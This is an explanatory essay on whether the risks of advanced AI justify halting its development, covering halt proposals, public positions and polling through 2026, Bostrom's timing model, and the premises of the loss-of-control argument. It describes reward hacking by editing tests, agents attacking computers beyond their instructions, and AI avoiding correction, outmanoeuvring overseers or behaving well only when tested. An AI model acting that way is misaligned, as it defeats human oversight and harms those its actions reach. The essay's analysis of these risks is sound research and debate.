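# Whether the Risks of Advanced AI Justify Halting Its Development, and How to Estimate Those Risks from Technical Evidence

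## What a halt would mean, and who argues for and against one

A halt to AI development would mean that developers stop building more capable AI models, either permanently or until a stated condition is met. Campaigners have asked for one since at least 2023. The idea became a central political issue in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said that their own industry was moving too fast. Supporters of a halt most fear superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry that it could lead to a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes. Opponents answer that a halt would do more harm than good, or could not work. Much of the disagreement stems from how developers make these models.

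### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. It is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the network's weights, which are many billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers write the program that arranges the calculation and the program that adjusts the weights, but nobody writes the weights directly.

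Training sets the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, the network processes text and at each point assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the fragment that follows, the training program records a loss of −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The program then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and applies it. After trillions of words, the weights encode grammar, facts and a good deal of programming and mathematics, because all of these help to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the second stage, the model attempts tasks, and a person, another model or an automatic test scores the attempts. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This does much to turn a text predictor into an agent, a system that takes many steps toward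 a goal, for example by running programs and searching the web.

Developers cannot simply look up what a model aims at. ("Aim" here means only that the model's actions reliably push toward some outcome; it implies nothing about feelings.) The code specifies how to train the model but doesn't state what the trained model will aim at, and the weights are a giant table of numbers. Interpretability research, which tries to read a model's internal computations, provides partial information. For the rest, developers rely on the model's behaviour, which can fit more than one aim. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and grades it with automatic tests. A model that aims at working software and a model that aims at passing the tests will act identically as long as the tests catch every fault. Both get the same score, so training does not favour either.

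When the tests have a gap, a model may edit them or write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Earning a high score in training or testing without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Misalignment is the broader term for a model pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend. Alignment is the attempt to prevent that, or, as Huamani puts it in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), to make models' actions match human values and intentions. A reward hack is a nuisance in a coding exercise, but the case for a halt rests on what the same kind of fault would do in a system that people could no longer switch off.

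Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, makes the problem more pressing. It could shorten the time left for finding such faults, and a faulty model would help train the next one. Accounts differ on whether it has begun, partly because they define it differently. Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) describes it as a future milestone, a system that improves itself with little or no human help, and reports that some AI executives place it three to five years away. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts its start across the industry at roughly the summer of 2026. Amodei is referring to a partial form, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building AI.

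### Four proposals with similar names

People who want restraint ask for at least four different things, and news reports often run them together.

| Proposal | What developers would have to stop | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent cap at human ability | Building any AI that surpasses people across the board | Nothing |
| Prohibition until conditions are met | Building superintelligence | The conditions coming true, however long that takes |
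| Temporary pause | Training models beyond some size or capability | A date, or a decision to resume |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; capabilities grow more slowly | Safety work catching up |

A pause takes effect immediately because it applies to the next training run. A prohibition on superintelligence restricts developers only when they are about to build it, and frontier models could keep improving until then. Somebody therefore has to decide where that point is and notice when a company gets near it. These categories can overlap. If a prohibition lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, and they never agree, it lasts as long as a cap would. A pause with no end date is also hard to distinguish from a prohibition. Pacing lets capabilities keep growing, so it is not a halt.

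Different beliefs would also justify each proposal. Someone who thinks a year or two of research would make advanced AI much safer has a reason to want a pause or pacing, but not yet a cap. A cap requires the stronger premise that no amount of research will make superintelligence controllable, or that people would be worse off living alongside machines that outdo them at everything, even if those machines obeyed. None of the best-known calls for a halt since 2023 includes a permanent cap in its text.

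### The calls, from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. A second letter that year, from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, acknowledged a risk of human extinction from AI but did not call for a halt.

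Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went much further in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it, and that governments should therefore stop its development worldwide.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October 2025, and most later campaigns rely on it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Its preamble welcomes AI tools that could bring health and prosperity, so the prohibition would apply to only one kind of AI.

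The signatories are unusually varied. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter adds Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, seven former members of Congress, and researchers employed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time also signed. The Statement's own site has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters appears to give 134,015. The larger figure is probably the later one,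 since signatures accumulate.

Dean Ball and other critics objected that the Statement gives no details of how a moratorium would work and ignores how hard one would be to carry out, according to the same newsletter. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of a petition, but the Statement's conditions are still vague because it does not specify which scientists, or how much of the public, would have to agree.

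The demand gained wider support in March 2026, when American unions, including the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside religious and family organisations. The declaration on *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats the Statement's two conditions and adds design rules, including that no AI system should be able to replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown.

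In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI threatened humanity. Within days Amodei published his essay, in which he calls for outside evaluators inside each company and for coordination, first among companies and then among governments. He says he wrote it because of the speed-up from recursive self-improvement and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him.

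Reuters reported this as a call for "a pause in the technology's development", but neither Amodei nor Altman had asked for one. The essay states that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Altman wrote that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The press is only partly to blame for the confusion, since the companies have themselves raised a stop as the most extreme possibility, though they have not committed to one. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the international agreements Amodei would like, from bans on a few obviously dangerous uses to a "full pacing, or even 'pause'", which he considers the hardest to get. A few days earlier, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written of deciding when development "should slow or stop".

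### Public opinion

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Those who said "too quickly" included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

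This is evidence that people want AI development to slow down, but the published results do not show how many of the 64% would accept a stop. A poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* on 18 September suggests that many would not. Its headline finding is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worry that models will act on their own to harm people.

Support for a prohibition looks stronger in polling by the Future of Life Institute, which wants one. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, cites the institute's finding that 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% favoured the status quo. The match with AP-NORC's figure is a coincidence, since the questions differ. It is easy to agree to wait until something is safe when the wording doesn't mention any drawbacks to waiting. The same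 survey work (Future of Life Institute, 2025) found that most people saw the benefits of expert-level and superhuman AI as good reasons to develop it, and that most also saw the risks as good reasons not to. At the least, the United States is far from meeting the Statement's second condition, public buy-in.

### Who holds which position in December 2026

The positions below are the latest that each person or group had made public by then, most of them between September and November.

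For a prohibition, or a pause without an end date:

- Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.
- The Future of Life Institute stands by the Statement. When world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed it on the institute's behalf and said that the urgency required practical solutions.
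- Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning shot, as Miotti argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).
- Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as the protein model AlphaFold. Companies could go on selling access to existing models. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Hendrycks used to prefer narrow technical rules and gave up on them after companies had blocked them for years.

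For a slowdown:

- Amodei wants pacing, by agreement among companies and, if possible, among rival governments.
- Altman accepts that safety checks will slow OpenAI down and thinks the cost worth paying.
- Musk agrees with Amodei. Huamani also records his suggestion that competitors get a week or two to examine each other's new models.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls Amodei's direction correct and proposes a standards body, probably with industry funding, to test frontier models.
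- Satya Nadella of Microsoft favours "deliberate pacing" but does not want a handful of companies to control it.
- The Center for AI Safety's petition, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, asks for a global slowdown through international agreements, which is milder than what the center's own director wants.

Against a coordinated slowdown or a halt:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta holds that each company has the incentive and the means to go at a safe pace. He points out, in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), that Meta delayed an AI agent by several months without asking anyone else to do the same.
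- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most of these models, sees no need for new laws, and has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", a remark that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026).
- President Donald Trump opposes slowing down because China might gain an advantage.
- Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere objects to letting a few powerful laboratories in one country set the limits for everybody.
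- Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, says that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".
- Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks a slowdown possible in theory and "highly unrealistic" as the world stands. Hers is a doubt about feasibility; she suggests other ways for governments to promote one.

Few of these opponents base their case on advanced AI being harmless. In Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), Zuckerberg grants that a company might pause over safety concerns and warns against racing toward recursive self-improvement. The opponents also raise different objections, and answering one could leave the others open. Zuckerberg disagrees with Amodei about whether companies will hold back without an agreement, Trump objects to what would be lost by holding back, and Hodak objects to how it would be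 enforced.

### What the decision depends on

Whether to halt AI development depends on a few quantities. They are easiest to consider in this order because the first determines how precisely the others must be estimated.

1. The threshold: how large a risk would justify waiting. The answer differs between a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and an impersonal view, which also counts the people who would exist in the future.
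2. The size of the harm that a halt might avert. Most of the argument concerns the catastrophe probability, *P*, the chance that deploying superintelligence at a given date ends in human extinction or permanent loss of control. Some harms of surpassing humans would remain even if people kept control, and they need a separate weighing.
3. The speed at which AI could move past human ability, and so the time left to act.
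4. The value of *P* and the width of the uncertainty around it, judging from expert opinion, from models that break a catastrophe into steps, and from tests and incidents involving real systems.
5. The rate of safety progress, *k*, which is the proportional rate per year at which further work lowers *P*, set against what each year of delay costs. If *k* is 0.1, a year of work removes about a tenth of the risk that remains; if *k* is near zero, a temporary pause buys almost nothing.
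6. The chance that a halt would hold, given that companies and governments would have reasons to break it.

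## How large a risk would justify waiting

Whether a given *P* is too high depends on what people would gain from superintelligence and how much safer it would become if they waited. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to calculate this. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who introduced many readers to the idea that AI might end humanity, compares AI development to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. If the patient can hold out for a while, a better surgeon may become available.

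The comparison is based on the person-affecting view. Nearly everyone alive today will die within a century if nothing changes, so they have a lot to gain from a gamble that might greatly extend their lives.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the model, the only options are to launch superintelligence today or never to launch it. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy without it at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People who faced that risk indefinitely would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has probability *P* of killing everyone immediately, it raises the life expectancy of existing people when

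(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *P* below about 97%.

This limit is high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom counts only extinction as the catastrophe. People might survive a permanent loss of control, so he thinks the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher still. That follows only if surviving would be better than dying. Several commenters on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that survival could be worse, for example if a few people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Outcomes like that would lower the tolerable risk.

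Most people who want restraint are asking for a delay, so the choice is not limited to building superhuman AI now or never building it. A permanent cap at human ability, though, would amount to never building it.

### How long to wait

Suppose that people face a hazard rate of *m*₀ before launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and that safety work lowers *P* at rate *k*. The effects of postponing the launch by one year are easiest to measure as fractions of the 1,400-year life that a successful launch would bring.

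- *P* falls by about *kP*, which adds *kP* to the chance of winning the prize.
- People live one more ordinary year. That is worth 1/1,400 of the prize, which equals *m*₁.
- A fraction *m*₀ of people die during the year, and each of them loses a 1 − *P* chance of the prize.

Waiting pays as long as *kP* + *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀(1 − *P*). Rearranging gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

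*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

Bostrom reaches the same result in an appendix, by writing life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finding its maximum.

Suppose *m*₀ is 1/40, *m*₁ is 1/1,400 and the starting *P* is 50%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *k* is 0.105 (slightly above 0.1, because the reduction is continuous). The threshold is then 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%, and *P* takes 9.4 years to fall that far. If *P* halves every year, *k* is 0.693, the threshold is about 3%, and the wait is 3.9 years. Both waits match Bostrom's published table. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* coded the model and found that one entry in the table is wrong. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

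Long waits make sense only in the middle of the range of *k*. Very fast safety work is soon finished, so a long wait is unnecessary. If the work goes very slowly, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, so the formula favours launching at once even if the risk is high. At 1% a year the threshold for waiting is 69%, so someone who starts from a *P* of 50% should not wait at all. With no progress, the threshold returns to the simple model's 97%. The formula does not determine how fast safety work lowers *P*, which is an empirical question.

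Assuming a post-launch life expectancy longer than 1,400 years would barely change the result. *m*₁ is already so small that setting it to zero raises the threshold in the first example only from 18.6% to 19.2%, which shortens the wait by about three months. Some commenters complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and one said, mistakenly, that a million years would have made an immediate launch optimal in all but extreme cases. Life expectancy matters much more if it is modest. At 60 years, the threshold is 6% and the wait is almost 20 years.

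The value of *m*₀ is a more serious problem. A constant hazard of 1/40 implies that 2.5% of people die each year. But Bostrom also cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The two rates differ because most people die old, while the model has people of every age dying at the same rate. Over the next decade or two, the actual rate among people now alive should be around 1% a year. Using 1% in the formula lowers the threshold in the first example from 19% to 8% and lengthens the wait from nine years to about seventeen. So even someone who cares only about existing people, and accepts the rest of the model, has reason to wait almost twice as long as the published table indicates.

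Averaging also leaves out large differences between people. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the formula gives a best wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait. He also considers the opposite view, that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years, which would make the best launch date much later. He replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mostly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

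### Counting people who do not exist yet

On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths weigh little against waiting, because new generations keep arriving to enjoy whatever a successful launch brings. The main cost is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity first. Call that background hazard *h*. If a successful launch would secure humanity's future, the same reasoning as before gives a threshold of

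*P* = *h*/(*k* + *h*).

Suppose *h* is 0.1% a year. With a starting *P* of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the threshold is just under 1%, and the wait is about 38 years. The table below compares several launch dates using Bostrom's mortality figures.

| Launch date | *P* at launch | Chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch | Life expectancy of someone alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
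| Now | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| In 9.4 years | 19% | 81% | 910 years |
| In 20 years | 6% | 92% | 810 years |
| In 38 years | 1% | 95% | 565 years |

Every row assumes the same facts about AI, safety research and death rates. Someone who prefers the second row and someone who prefers the last disagree about whose lives count, and no experiment on a frontier model would settle that. The gap between the optimal waits widens when safety work is slow. At 1% a year, the optimal wait is zero under the person-affecting formula and 170 years under the impersonal one.

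The answer within each view still depends on the facts. The impersonal answer, for example, is sensitive to *h*, for which 0.1% a year is only an illustrative value. If *h* were 1% a year, the wait would be about 17 years and the threshold about 9%; if it were 0.01%, the wait would be about 60 years and the threshold about 0.1%. A person who takes the impersonal view and thinks the world is already very dangerous could therefore favor a shorter wait than one who thinks it is fairly safe.

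Under the impersonal formula, waiting forever is never the best choice as long as *h* stays constant. Something would eventually destroy humanity, so even a very risky attempt at superintelligence is better than never trying. Anyone who defends a permanent cap on impersonal grounds has to believe that people can reduce the background hazard without superintelligence, or that a long human future without it would be valuable enough in itself.

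Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for future work, but he had already shown in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about whether people value humanity's future apart from the welfare of those already alive. One doubted it, citing falling birth rates, politics that focuses on the living, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, did not treat human extinction as uniquely bad. Another imagined a world in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives out a happy life. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, the commenter said, though there is little wrong with it if only the welfare of existing people counts. Both commenters may be right, since people can care about the future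 of humanity and still care more about their own parents.

A mixture of the two views leads to much longer waits than the pure person-affecting one, because near the person-affecting optimum, waiting longer greatly reduces the risk while taking relatively little from existing people's life expectancy. The commenter who found the misprint also calculated what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting *P* of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, by which time *P* is about 6%, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. Similarly, in the table above, waiting 20 years rather than 9.4 reduces existing people's expected years by about a tenth and the risk of catastrophe by two thirds.

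### Discounting and risk aversion

In the results so far, a year of life in the 31st century counts as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, so that each year counts for 3% less than the one before because it comes later. A 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and a 40-year life about 18. The limit in the now-or-never model drops from 97% to 44%. The best wait in the first example changes less, from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

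Assuming a better life after launch has the opposite effect. If it is twice as good as life now, the limit rises back to 72% and the wait falls to 6.7 years. But with a 3% discount rate and progress of 10% a year, an immediate launch is optimal only if *P* is below 34%, however good life after launch might be. Above 34%, people do better by waiting, because it improves their odds of reaching that life.

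Many people are also averse to gambling with their lives. Few would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom represents this by making each additional year worth less than the last, and he takes the degree of risk aversion from health economics. Adding this risk aversion to the version with discounting and a doubled quality of life lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

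In the first example, each of these adjustments changes the answer by a few years at most, but switching to the impersonal view adds almost thirty years.

### Pausing at the last moment

A constant *k* is unrealistic, because safety researchers may learn more from an existing system than from guesses about a future one. Bostrom therefore splits the timeline at the point when developers could first deploy AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term he does not separate sharply from superintelligence). After that point, safety work in his scenarios lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, then 5 or 10% a year, and eventually 2%. The first two stages together cut the risk roughly in half.

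With those numbers, the best policy is usually a short pause after the system exists. If AGI were available today with a *P* of 50%, the best pause would last 1.3 years if later safety progress runs at 5% a year, and 4.1 years if it runs at 10%. If decision-makers can also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best policy in the model is often to speed up, because people die and benefits are postponed during a delay, and because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner. Bostrom's slogan for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and it conflicts with calls for a halt now. At a starting *P* of 1%, the harm from delay is enough to make launching as early as possible, without a pause, the best policy. At higher risks, much of the reason to hurry is the assumed burst of safety progress. Starting from 50%, the best launch date is 4.1 years away with the burst and later progress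 of 10% a year, but 8.4 years away if progress runs at 10% throughout. Without the burst, then, there would be no need at that level of risk to speed up work on an AGI already due within eight years.

A late pause is also hard to time. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark of Anthropic notes that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife, where grabbing too early hurts and grabbing too late misses the chance. Decision-makers lack the known *P* and full control over the date that the calculation assumes.

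In one version of Bostrom's model, the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing. Such a test can reveal a very dangerous system but barely helps distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly, rather than to set a launch date in advance. This is close to the idea of prohibiting superintelligence until stated conditions are met. The plan depends on tests that a dangerous system cannot pass by behaving well only while it is tested, and on leaders who will act on a failure.

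Lack of control over the date is harder to express in a formula. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, including secret development and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. He says that for such reasons his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### The objection from killing 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that *P* could also stand for "the expected fraction of the human population that dies" at launch. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applied this reading to a hypothetical offer to extend the lives of 3% of people to 1,400 years by killing the other 97%. Under the now-or-never model, humanity should accept, because average life expectancy would be 3% of 1,400, or 42 years, which is slightly better than the 40 expected otherwise.

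Almost everyone would find that monstrous, and the commenter argued that the original gamble is worse. The 3% who survived the massacre could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive. So anyone who rejects the massacre and cares even slightly about future generations should reject the gamble too. The same comparison applies to the more careful models, with lower numbers. If *P* starts at 50% and progress is 5% a year, the timing formula recommends launching when the risk is still 32%.

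Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only what would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that choosing people to kill may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. He also said that the massacre produces a very unequal result, which many people object to for its own sake.

This reply weakens the comparison, because our horror at the massacre may come from the deliberate killing or the inequality. But if those things matter, a gain in life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch. A company that knowingly takes a 32% chance of killing everyone is also doing more than letting technology advance.

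The same commenter raised a weaker objection, that the launch would never come. If the model's recommended wait is three years today, and average life expectancy is still 40 years next year, the recommended wait would supposedly be three years again. But it would be shorter, because *P* will have fallen in the meantime while the threshold stays the same. Bostrom does say that people might postpone forever if those in charge are always healthy and not very old, since each new group of leaders may prefer to leave the risk to the next.

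### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of recklessness. He grants that Bostrom says openly that he considers only existing people, but thinks this works as a "deniability clause". Readers will come away thinking that rushing is wise, and Bostrom can always say that he was only exploring one view. Haggstrom says he would have nightmares about policymakers reading the paper.

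He cites a case where the model's optimal choice is to launch immediately at a *P* of 95%. That result holds only if safety work makes no progress. If safety work progresses at 10% a year, the optimal wait from the same starting risk is 15.5 years.

Haggstrom's criticism of how the model treats existing people is stronger. The model counts the length and quality of their lives but mostly ignores what they want. Haggstrom suspects that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they would not say 95%, or even 1%, and would find the question absurd. Jan Kulveit made a related point in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*: people want their children to live happy lives and the world not to end. People alive now have these wishes, so even a person-affecting view ought to include them. Bostrom replied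 that concern for one's children favours delay while concern for one's ageing parents favours speed, and that the two may roughly cancel out. That answers the point about family, but no matching wish favours speed to offset the wish that humanity should continue. Bostrom accepted that this wish needed a separate analysis.

Another commenter applied the same reasoning to earlier generations. They were dying too, so it would have supported risking the whole human future on any slim chance of a much longer life. If each generation had found and taken such a gamble, we would probably not be here.

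The surgery comparison also leaves out who decides. A heart patient chooses to have the operation and is the only one who dies if it fails. Haggstrom would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't require everyone's consent because that would amount to a ban. He calls Bostrom's silence on who decides "shockingly elitist". In the comments, Bostrom said that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it, and that such a study might help the patient decide. That is reasonable, but it means that nobody can cite the 97% figure as permission to launch. Polls so far show no sign that a majority would agree, even in the United States.

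A rule that requires consent needs a default for when people don't give it, and Haggstrom's default is not to build. Someone dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure could ask why people who want to wait need nobody's consent. The usual answer is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. Someone who accepts that distinction will set a much lower limit on *P* than any calculation of expected life-years gives.

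### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom himself names two large omissions, the impersonal view and a group of "arcane" considerations such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He also told commenters that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, and that he sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics.

Commenters also objected, within the person-affecting view, that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, in which case fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date back considerably, and he models what would happen if death rates collapsed, but he does not estimate how likely this is. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the formula's threshold in the first example would fall from 19% to 10%,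 and the wait would rise from nine years to about fifteen. A halt that left medical AI alone could therefore reduce deaths during the wait.

### Economic models and fixed safety limits

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI system that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

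A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, each year of running it brings a 1% chance of extinction, and people initially value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, they should run the AI for 40 years and accept a cumulative risk of 33%. If every doubling is worth half as much as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%. People who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more goods, which is why *Life and Growth* (2016), an earlier paper by Jones, treats safety as a luxury that richer societies buy more of.

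When Jones also considers AI that lowers death rates, the tolerable risk rises a great deal. People are then risking their lives to live longer, and extra years lose their appeal more slowly than extra consumption. This is how Bostrom gets such high limits, which suggests asking anyone who cites them how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. The case for accepting a large *P* is strong only if people would also live much longer, and it is poor if they would mostly just be richer.

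Safety regulators usually set a fixed limit instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of operating a reactor. Under certification guidance for airliners, any failure that would destroy the aircraft should be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. These are rates for repeated activities, so they do not carry over directly to *P*, which is a one-time chance. Still, suppose a government allowed a launch only once *P* was below 1 in 10,000. Starting from 50%, *P* would take about 81 years to reach that limit if it fell by 10% a year, and about 12 years if it halved every year.

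Fixed limits make sense for reactors and airliners because delay does fairly little harm. A country that postpones a nuclear plant can burn gas instead. If superintelligence would save a large share of the people now alive, a limit that ignores the deaths caused by waiting is harder to defend. On the other hand, a reactor accident leaves survivors who can learn from it and extinction would not, which is a reason to be stricter about AI. The impersonal formula accounts for both considerations. With safety progress of 10% a year, it gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 only if the background risk of extinction is about 1 in 100,000 a year.

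## The argument that AI beyond human ability could not be controlled

Any estimate of *P* needs some account of how superintelligence could go wrong. The most influential one is an argument that developers could not control AI much more capable than themselves. It has five premises:

1. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and many different aims lead to such behaviour.
2. A capable agent with almost any of those aims gains by keeping power and avoiding correction.
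3. A system far more capable than its overseers could get round them.
4. Safety methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first system able to take over, and after that failure there is no second try.
5. No known method closes this gap.

If all five are true, building superintelligence with present methods would probably lead to a loss of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are nearly certain of all five. Paul Christiano accepts weaker versions, which leave a real chance that things go well. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers supply the score. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He explained his view in November 2026, in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he spoke as a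 private citizen.

### Premise 1: training does not settle what a model aims at

A model that scores well on software tests could have any of several aims. Yudkowsky and Soares think this problem is general, and they compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. For most of prehistory, that taste led people to energy-rich food. Then people invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) applies the comparison to a model trained to win people's approval. Such a model might get the most approval by drugging people if it had enough control over its surroundings.

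According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton regard RLHF as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting a high score, not for helping anyone. This goes further than premise 1. Wherever graders make mistakes, a model that aims at the score outscores one that aims at the task, so training pushes toward the wrong aim. If several aims scored equally well, training would have no tendency to favour a bad one.

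The comparison with evolution has an obvious weakness. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that no engineer oversaw evolution, ready to pause it, try some clever test cases and change the procedure. AI developers can do all of that, and they also need products that customers find useful and that comply with the law.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the premise on different grounds in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Many bad aims are compatible with a high score, but the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks never work. Of the weight settings that fit a set of labelled photographs, far more fail on new photographs than succeed. Trained networks usually succeed anyway, because training finds some solutions much more easily than others. The number of bad aims is therefore weak evidence of how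 likely training is to produce one. This is a good reply to the claim that a model's aims will be more or less random, but a weaker one to Christiano, because a model can learn a grader's consistent mistake as efficiently as anything else.

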